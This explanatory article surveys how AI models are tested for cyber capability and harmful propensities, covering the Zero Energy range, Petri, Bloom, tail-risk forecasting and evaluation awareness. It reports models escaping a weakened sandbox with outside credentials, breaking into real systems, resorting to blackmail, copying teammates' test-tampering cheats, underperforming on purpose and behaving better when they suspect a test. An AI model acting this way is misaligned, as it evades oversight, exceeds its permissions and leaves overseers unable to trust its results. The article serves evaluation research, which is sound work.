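Other conditions made the task easier. The range ran automated security software, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations rely on.

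The most awkward problem was a setup error. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, although they still had no login credentials. The test therefore began as if an attacker had already got partway in. It is strong evidence of what the models can do from that point, but weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

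Lack of internet access worked against the models, and Help Net Security notes that better scaffolding, larger budgets or a person guiding the model could all improve the results. AISI regards its findings as a floor for the models' abilities. That is reasonable for this task, but the models may not succeed as reliably against a defended network. The test had no defenders, who could stop some attacks that would otherwise succeed, and it provides no way to estimate how often that would happen.

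Peter Haigh of the NCSC similarly wrote that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks by themselves.

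### How the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two main thresholds for cyber ability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of all levels of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal.

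GPT-5.6 Sol was at the High level. While GPT-6 Astra was still in development, OpenAI said that early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical. This is a sensible way to use a threshold when tests are imperfect, because the developer has to show that the ability is absent. OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical at its launch in November, and AISI said that its results supported that rating for both Astra models.

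Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second definition. It matches that definition closely because the models received only a goal, faced a hardened network with no planted weakness, and did original research to get through it. The match is weakest on starting access, because the models were given extra access and a complete attack would normally include getting in. The test provides little evidence about the first definition because it used one simulated company, while that definition concerns many critical real-world systems.

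If the setup error had made the range easy, GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, would probably have solved it at least once. Its failures suggest that the test separates models above the threshold from those below it, although one model below the threshold is a small sample.

Another outside tester, Irregular, reached a less alarming result. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% success on individual tasks both in simulating network attacks and in finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict AISI's finding, since the two organisations used different targets and may have set different standards for "hardened". The almost unchanged score for avoiding detection is also a reason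 for caution about how the Astra models would fare against active defenders, which Zero Energy did not include.

OpenAI released the models with stronger safeguards. It reports that, on its own set of attempts to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can make more than one request. If each had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, ten requests would more likely than not produce at least one forbidden answer. OpenAI also made the model more cautious with high-risk accounts and expanded its monitoring of them, which could catch someone who keeps trying.

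### Checking a training choice

Capability tests can also show whether a developer has succeeded in making a model less dangerous. Moonshot, a Chinese company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and modify it. Safeguards around such a model offer limited protection, because its developer can't easily monitor use or restrict access once other people have copies.

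Moonshot removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning environments, while trying to keep the model's general programming skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures.

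The two versions were otherwise similar, so the filtering plausibly caused the difference between them. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%. But the model still passed about four in five tasks, so it kept most of the ability, and K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor despite the filtering. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general programming skill, since finding a flaw in a program requires understanding the program.

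Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The comparison between its two versions can't show whether it met that aim. That would require comparing K3.1 Pro with the strongest models already available, on the same tasks. British and American government testers made such a comparison for the earlier Kimi K3. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for the strongest earlier open-weight model and step 28.5 for the leading American models. The steps are unequal, so these numbers only roughly indicate how far apart the models are.

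Elicitation matters even more for open-weight models, because people who download one can train it further. To measure how well filtering works, a developer should therefore try to restore the missing ability and record how much data and computing that takes. If a few hours of extra training brought the score back to 90%, the filtering would offer little protection against a determined group, though it might still stop people who lack the skill to retrain a model.

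### When models pass every test

A test can rule out a danger only while models fail it. If a model can't solve a simplified version of a task with generous help, it probably can't do the harder real task either. But once it passes, testers know only that it is at least as capable as the test requires.

Models now pass many of these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about some of the older ones in training. The rebuilt test can still measure improvement, at least until the newer flaws become widely known.

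Harder tests take time to build, and models improve in the meantime. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. In December 2025, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete without help was doubling every eight months. At that rate, models would be handling tasks about one and a half times as long by the end of a five-month project, so developers have to make a new cyber test much too hard for the best current models.

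When tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, a developer can't argue that a model is safe because it lacks that ability. The developer has to assume the model has it and show that safeguards prevent misuse. This is harder to show, because testers have to consider all the ways someone might get past the safeguards. OpenAI reports that in a test of GPT-5.5, experts at AISI found a single pattern that defeated the model's safeguards across all the harmful cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. A developer can fix a weakness like that after testers report it, but blocking known attacks is only limited evidence that the safeguards will block new ones.

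This argument also can't rely on every developer keeping control of its model. Haigh expects openly available models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, citing AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months. Tests of the best closed models can therefore give other people some warning. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC advised organisations to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

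### What outside testers need

Developers have an interest in favourable results, so governments and the public need outside testing. But outside testers depend on developers for access, and too little access can make a model look safer than it is. In particular, testers need access to the model both with and without its safeguards.

Testers also need time. According to Constantin, AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch lasted four days. Only two of GPT-6 Astra's median-length runs would have fit in that time one after the other, so testers with a short window need a computing budget large enough to run many copies at once.

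In guidance published in May 2026, OpenAI asks outside testers to first state the claim a test is meant to support, because that claim determines the right setup.

| Claim | Appropriate setup |
|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest tools, scaffolding and budget that a capable user would reasonably have |
| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with shared scaffolding or a standard set of scaffolds chosen in advance |
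| The safeguards can withstand a certain kind of attacker | The strongest attack that this attacker could credibly make, within a defined budget |

Testers can easily go wrong by using the second setup to support the first claim. Identical scaffolding makes a comparison fair, but it may leave out a feature that one of the models needs to perform at its best. The third setup also requires a realistic budget limit, since testers with far more resources than the attacker could exaggerate the danger.

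Under the guidance, testers should also report the model and its settings, the tools, the number of attempts, the time and the cost. They should check whether the model succeeded by cheating or because it had already seen the answers, and whether it failed because it refused, the task was broken or it deliberately underperformed. These checks often require the model's written reasoning and other records of the run. OpenAI says it has given METR and Apollo access to such records since GPT-5, and that it now gives evaluators specific advice on getting the best performance from its models. It also asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its AI programming tool, because a simpler setup might miss what ordinary users can do with the model.

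These are good requirements, but they come from one of the companies under test, which has a stake in the results. A developer knows best how to get the most out of its model, so its advice should improve elicitation. Still, a tester who relied only on that advice could miss an approach that the developer hadn't thought of or didn't want tried. Outside testers therefore also need the freedom to choose their own tasks and methods, and to publish results that the developer dislikes.

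## Testing for harmful behaviour

Safety teams measure a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, because a model that can break into a company's network may never try to, and a much weaker model may often lie to its users. Propensity is how often a model behaves in a given way when it is free to do otherwise. The teams look for behaviour such as deceiving users, cheating on tasks, helping with crimes and resisting shutdown.

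One genuine success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but one harmful act is much weaker evidence about a model's propensity to cause harm. A model that deletes a log file during a test to hide its mistake might do so in half of all similar situations or in one of every 10,000, and a developer would respond very differently to those two rates. The rate can also change with details such as whether the user seems to approve or whether the model has an honest alternative. Testers therefore need to try many situations that resemble real use, and to repeat each one several times because chance affects what the model writes.

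More effort at elicitation makes the result of a capability test more accurate, but in a propensity test, pressure on the model can create the behaviour that the tester wants to measure. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025), which introduces a testing tool from Anthropic, includes a sabotage test that instructs the model to pursue a malicious goal in secret. According to the paper, the test was meant to measure whether the model could do this, rather than whether it had any motive of its own. A high score is a reason to worry about people who would give such instructions, but it doesn't show that the model would sabotage anyone's work unprompted.

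### Questions, attacks and temptations

The simplest propensity test is a fixed set of questions. DarkBench, for example, uses 110 prompts that ask for comparisons between AI companies and their products, to test whether models favour particular brands. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions that describe a situation and offer two actions, one of which would give the model more power or keep it running. Software can read the probability the model assigns to the harmful option, so nobody has to judge an answer. Fixed questions make it easy to compare models, but developers may train on them once they are public. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choice between two options might not match what it does when it can write or do anything.

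In red teaming, people try to provoke failures and adjust their approach in response to the model's replies. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published 38,961 such attempts in 2022. Of the models they tested, those trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to provoke as model size increased, while the other kinds did not. Red teamers can find failures that nobody thought to write a test question about. But their success rate depends on their skill and persistence, so it isn't an estimate of how often ordinary users will see a failure.

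A language model can also write the attacks, so evaluators can try thousands of them. Some automated methods optimise a prompt until it produces the harmful behaviour. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find a failure so rare that no user would encounter it, or miss a common one because it explored the wrong kind of input.

A third method is to write a scenario that gives the model a reason to act harmfully. Lynch and colleagues (2025) placed models in simulated companies where the models' goals conflicted with those of the people in charge, and checked whether the models resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential information. A good scenario makes the harmful action possible without instructing the model to take it, and includes an acceptable alternative. Writing one by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers often have only a few, and their results may depend on accidental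 details of the story.

### How often Claude models went outside their sandbox

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested on a larger scale whether models would misbehave when tempted. It deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed computing environment that keeps a model's actions away from other systems, and ran more than 1,800 scenarios in it. A model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

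| Model | Scenarios with use of outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

The drop from 39% to 3.1% across three versions of Mythos is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios in 1,800, which is too small to be meaningful. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the Mythos 5.2 result probably also applies to Fable 5.2, the version open to everyone.

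In most of these scenarios, a model could solve the task only by breaking out of the sandbox. A capability test that counted solved tasks would therefore have credited the escapes and ranked Mythos 5 above its better-behaved successor. The 3.1% rate does not apply to ordinary work, where few tasks require a model to break out of anything. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its low rate harder to interpret.

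### Exploring with Petri

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool meant to reduce the work of building test scenarios. One language model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the environment of the model under test. Another, the judge, scores the conversation.

A researcher begins by writing an instruction for the auditor in ordinary language. One example in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) has the auditor pose as a partner in a wealth management firm who wants investment advice. Among the client files, the auditor leaves a note that the firm will update the system the next day to push every client towards high-risk investments, because these earn higher fees. The researcher wants to know whether the model will try to protect its current goals from the update.

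The auditor then writes the opening messages, invents tools such as email or file access, and makes up their outputs. If an approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another, or write the beginning of the model's next reply. When the conversation ends, the judge quotes important passages and uses them to summarise the transcript and score it from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as user deception and self-preservation. Anthropic found that the judge was considerably less likely to invent details when it had to quote passages first. Finally, the researcher reads the most worrying transcripts and revises the instructions.

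In a pilot study, Anthropic ran 111 instructions on 14 models. Five models each served as auditor and judge, which gave 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each model under test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied as the safest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic called concerning, most often in extreme simulated situations. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Anthropic warns that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because many of the instructions don't try to produce the behaviour being scored. If only ten of the 111 instructions give a model a reason to deceive, a model that deceives in all ten will still have a low average score for deception.

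Anthropic checked the judges mainly against one another. When the same judge scored a transcript twice, the scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models, including itself, as less misaligned than the other judges did, while o4-mini mostly gave scores of 1 or 10 and underrated worrying transcripts. As an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the model under test about 10% of the time. Judges that agree with one another may still disagree with people, and Anthropic recommends that people read a representative sample of transcripts themselves.

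Anthropic says it has used Petri as part of its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the conversations more realistic. The version in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, developed with AISI's red team, has more than 170 scenarios.

### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

Petri is useful for discovering what a model might do. Once researchers know which behaviour concerns them, they can use Bloom to estimate how common it is. They supply a definition, optional example conversations and the settings, and language models carry out four stages:

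1. Understanding: a model reads the definition and examples, and writes a detailed account of the behaviour and why it matters.
2. Ideation: a model invents scenarios that could bring out the behaviour, each with a situation, a simulated user and a set of instructions for the model under test.
3. Rollout: a model acts out each scenario, playing the user and the tools, until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
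4. Judgment: a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model summarises the whole set.

The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues measured this for 16 models and four behaviours: covert sabotage under orders, self-preservation, encouraging a user's delusions, and a model favouring itself when acting as a judge. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, and the rates were mostly similar across sets.

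The last behaviour is a model's bias towards an option that is supposedly its own when it has to pick the best of several. Bloom ranked four Claude models in the same order as an earlier Anthropic test had, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer reduced its bias because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry, not because it chose more evenly among the options. The bias rate alone would not have shown this difference.

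Because nobody knows the true rate of such behaviour in an ordinary model, Gupta and colleagues gave a model hidden instructions to behave oddly in one of ten ways, such as flattering users or becoming more and more cheerful. They then ran Bloom on both the altered and the unaltered model. Bloom clearly distinguished the two for every behaviour except self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the unaltered model already promoted itself about as much. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect strong tendencies, but weaker evidence that it can detect subtle ones, because a model explicitly told to flatter people probably does so more obviously than one that learned to in training.

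The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.1's correlation is about 0.75 to 0.92. Part of the two models' advantage may come from the judge instructions, which the researchers had refined by studying those models' mistakes.

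The choice of model for the rollout stage can change the scores a lot. The artificially cheerful model scored about 6 points higher than the normal one when Opus 4.1 played the user, but only about 1 point higher when GPT-5 did. The researchers also measured how stable the ranking of four Claude models for self-favouring was when the settings changed, using Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (full agreement). It was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and only 0.38 when they varied how much the models running the test reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as least biased in nearly every case, but the order of the other three was unstable. A rate from Bloom can therefore be interpreted only alongside its settings, which Gupta and colleagues ask users to cite.

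### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

When a behaviour is rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases, as with the detectors of reward hacking, and inflate the measured rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of 10,000 conversations, and the judge detects 90% of these cases but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 90 real cases and 198 harmless conversations, 288 in total. The measured rate is therefore 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and 69% of the flags are false.

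This also makes the difference between models look smaller. A model that never misbehaves would still have an observed rate of 2.0%, only about a third lower than the first model's.

If testers know how often the judge errs, they can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of real cases that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. In the example, (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) gives 0.01, which is correct. But the result depends heavily on f. Suppose the testers estimated f by reading 500 harmless conversations, ten of which the judge had flagged. The 95% interval for f would run from roughly 0.8% to 3.2%, so the corrected rate could be anything from zero to 2.4%.

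Forty hand-scored transcripts are far too few to correct a low rate. They can show that a judge ranks transcripts much as people do, which is enough to find the ones most worth reading. For rare behaviour, it is usually better to have people read every flagged transcript. This removes the false alarms, but people must also read some unflagged transcripts to estimate how many cases the judge missed.

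### Failures too rare to see in a test

Suppose a model goes through 1,000 trials without a failure, and the judge makes no mistakes. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^1000. It falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. In a million uses, that rate would produce about 3,000 failures. For any large number of clean trials n, the bound is roughly 3/n, so showing that failures happen less than once in a million uses would take about three million clean trials.

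Jones and colleagues found a way to learn more from tests in which the model never fails. Each harmful prompt has some probability of producing a failure, even if the model refuses it when tested. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 is more dangerous than one it refuses 999,999 times in a million, but both will almost certainly look safe if tested once. If testers can measure these probabilities, they can see how the highest ones rise as they try more prompts, and extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts.

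The researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To avoid sampling enormous numbers of answers, they mostly calculated the probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer. Their law for the most dangerous prompts is

−log Q(n) = C / n^k

where Q(n) is the probability of failure that only one prompt in n exceeds. C and k are constants, which they fitted to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. The form of the law comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

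Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the law it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore fail with a probability of about 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 with about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. Someone who tries that last prompt 100 times would probably get a harmful answer, even though every prompt in the test was very unlikely to produce one.

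When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, including tests with only 100 prompts, 72% were. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones.

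Even with an error as large as tenfold, a developer can use such a forecast to spot a problem that a test with no harmful responses would miss. Its main weakness is the assumption that future prompts will resemble those in the test. Real attackers learn from the model's refusals and change their approach, which Jones and colleagues did not study. They also checked their forecasts only up to the number of prompts they could run, which is far below the billions of requests a popular model receives.

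*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a similar approach with 309 queries, each paraphrased 25 ways. Estimates from 30% of these 7,725 prompts gave a good approximation of the chance that a prompt in the remaining 70% would exceed a given level of risk. This is an easier test than forecasting a hundredfold increase, because the second group was only about twice as large as the first.

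### Cheating that spreads between agents

The tests described so far examine a model working alone. But companies increasingly use teams of AI agents that read and build on each other's work, and a model's propensities may change when it works with other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Preregistration means that Vaid committed to the design and analysis before seeing the results.

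Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code tailored to them, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated, even though it had an easy way to be honest. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

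When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 cheated, and teammates' cheating had a much larger effect.

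| Condition | Cheated | Comparison | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record showed an accepted cheat | 94% | The record showed only honest work | 4% |
| The record showed an accepted cheat | 96% | A line added that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% | New problem, after an empty record | 32% |
| Network of 256 agents, a neighbour cheated | 44% | Same networks, no neighbour cheated | 2% |

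Rejecting cheats didn't stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test. Warnings from an honest teammate worked better, but mainly if they came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, and 82% copied one marked as accepted.

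The headline rates describe gpt-5.6-luna more than AI agents in general, because 16,129 of the 20,111 agents ran on it. Other models reacted differently. When they could see a single accepted cheat, gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. By the calculation for clean trials, 84 trials without cheating are still consistent with a true cheating rate of up to 3.5%.

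Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Even among these similar tasks, cheating varied by problem. In the large networks, it rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem, while none of 3,055 agents cheated on another. Cheating carried over to a new problem within a single conversation, but this effect mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% cheated, compared with 32% after an empty record).

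Outside the laboratory, agents that see a cheat may also differ from those that don't. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents shared exploits on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have influenced them less than the spread of the behaviour suggests. Vaid avoided this problem in most of the experiments by planting the record, so agents could come across a cheat without looking for one.

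Testing a model alone can greatly underestimate its propensity for harmful behaviour when it works in a team. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see the graded work of others.

### Whether contrived scenarios exaggerate the danger

In a test for harmful behaviour, a model may find a secret memo and an unguarded password and learn of an imminent shutdown, all within a few minutes. Few real users create such a situation, so a sceptic could reasonably object that the model is acting out a story with an obvious villain, where something dramatic has to happen.

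Some of Anthropic's own results support this objection. During the Petri pilot, models given tools and told to act on their own sometimes reported a fictional company's wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic then wrote versions in which the company did nothing wrong. In one, the company released clean water into the ocean, which was safe according to the documents, but staff wanted to keep it quiet. Models still sometimes tried to report the company, though less often than when it had done something harmful, so they were evidently responding in part to how the story was set up.

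The simulated users also behaved unlike real ones. Compared with people in a large collection of real chats, Petri's auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. These flaws can bias the results in either direction, because a model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual.

Harmful behaviour appears much less common in real use than in tests. Mythos 5.1 went outside its sandbox in 21% of the temptation scenarios, but Anthropic found that behaviour such as working around safety checks occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored completions. The two figures measure somewhat different behaviour, and they can both be right because the overall rate is the share of situations that contain a temptation multiplied by how often the model misbehaves when tempted. If one completion in 2,000 offered a comparable temptation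 and the model misbehaved in 20% of those cases, the overall rate would be 0.01%.

Harmful behaviour matters even if it appears only in rare situations, because a popular model handles so many requests that such situations arise every day. A rate of 0.01% still means 100 cases in every million. It is also little reassurance if the model believes it is in a story. In four tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems.

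A rate from contrived scenarios therefore poorly predicts how often a model will misbehave in real use, but it works well for comparing two versions of a model under the same temptation. The harmless-company experiment also shows how to test for exaggeration. Researchers can remove the wrongdoing, the dramatic hints or the unrealistic details one at a time and see whether the rate changes. To forecast misbehaviour from these rates, a developer would also need records of real use that show how often each kind of temptation comes up.

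## Whether test behaviour predicts behaviour in use

A developer who finds that a model misbehaves in 3% of test scenarios usually wants to know how it will behave after release. The test can predict this only if its scenarios resemble those in real use and the model acts the same way in both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. It also warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

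Test scenarios can differ from real use because testers design them to produce the behaviour. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes how Lynch and colleagues built their blackmail scenario. When a model looked for a harmless way out, such as emailing the chief executive, they added a line saying the chief executive was on a plane, and they kept removing such options. Lynch defended the method as a way to educate people about the risks. The results show that a model can resort to blackmail, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often an office assistant would do so.

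Even realistic scenarios can give misleading results if the model suspects a test. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 scenarios, suspects a test in 960 of them, and misbehaves in 30. If its suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, it would misbehave in about 3% of similar situations in use. But if it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, all 30 cases come from the other 40 scenarios, so it misbehaves 75% of the time when it doesn't suspect one. Testers could check which scenarios the 30 cases came from, but only if the model always reveals its suspicion.

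A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may take risks it would avoid if it thought real people could get hurt.

### Asking a model whether it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. The simplest way to measure it is to show the model a conversation and ask whether it came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real chats and programming sessions. Each model answered up to five questions per transcript, chosen from a pool of 20 to suit that model. Some questions asked directly about testing, while others asked, for example, whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

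The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 would give a random test transcript a higher score than a random real one about 89% of the time. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best.

Asking a model whether a conversation is a test may make it rate every conversation as more likely to be one. AUROC partly solves this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a real conversation scores 0.2 and a test scores 0.6, raising both by 0.2 leaves their order unchanged. AUROC doesn't help if the question mainly raises the scores of unusual but real conversations.

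The wording of the question also affects how often a model's answers identify a transcript as a test. GPT-5.4 was given transcripts from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, and from a small version of SWE-bench. When asked about the transcripts' origin, its answers pointed to a test more than 89% of the time, but when asked about the motivation behind them, they did so at most 5% of the time. Both answers can be reasonable, since fixing a real bug is a practical task even when it appears in a benchmark.

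Li and colleagues also found that the choice of real conversations can bias the results. They had six models judge real conversations from all six. Every judge found the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, and on average the judges mistook these for tests about 16 percentage points less often than they did the other conversations. Drawing most of the real conversations from one company's model can therefore make tests seem easier or harder to recognise than they are.

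Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

### Reading its reasoning and its internal activity

Testers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. This shows how often the model raises the possibility unprompted, and avoids asking a question that might arouse suspicion. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, so the method gives only a lower limit on how often it does so. Apollo Research found that models without written reasoning made such remarks less than 1% of the time, although they did not obviously behave as if they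 were unaware of the test.

A third approach is to look inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that separates tests from real use. They gave the model pairs of texts, one suggesting a test and the other real use, and subtracted the average activations for one group from those for the other. The result, called a linear probe, is a direction in the space of activations. A new text scores high if its activations point strongly in that direction.

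The probe Nguyen and colleagues chose had an AUROC of 0.816 on a separate set of examples. They used the same examples to pick the best of the model's 80 layers, so this result may be slightly optimistic. Tests often have a distinctive layout, so they also checked whether simpler clues would work as well. Prompt length reached an AUROC of only 0.584, and the number of special characters reached 0.598.

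They then applied the probe to four sets of prompts that researchers use to study deception. It classified as tests 100% of the prompts about insider trading, 94% of those about deliberate underperformance, 81% of the role-playing prompts and 37% of those in a set called AI Liar. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the figure for AI Liar was lower because its prompts are short and describe fairly realistic situations. The other results may partly reflect the content of the prompts. Some included replies prewritten by another model, and the probe tended to rate conversations with a deceptive reply as more test-like than those with an honest one.

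### Recognising a test without acting on it

None of these measurements shows that recognition changes a model's behaviour. To find out, researchers need to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether it acts differently.

Nguyen and colleagues tried this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Llama answered 58.6% correctly, but only 15.6% when told to underperform. Adding the probe's direction to the model's activations recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83%, raising accuracy to about 51%.

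Li and colleagues also tried features, which are directions in the activations that other researchers had already labelled by meaning. The best feature recovered 25% of the lost accuracy. But a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 21%, so changing the activations may have disrupted the underperformance without making the model represent its situation as real use. Experiments like this therefore need to test unrelated features as a control. Li and colleagues cite four works, including two Anthropic reports on its own models, in which changing directions related to awareness of being tested shifted behaviour relevant to safety.

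A comparison of tests with real use suggests that a model's guess about a test's purpose can matter more than whether it recognises the test. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a study of whether six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

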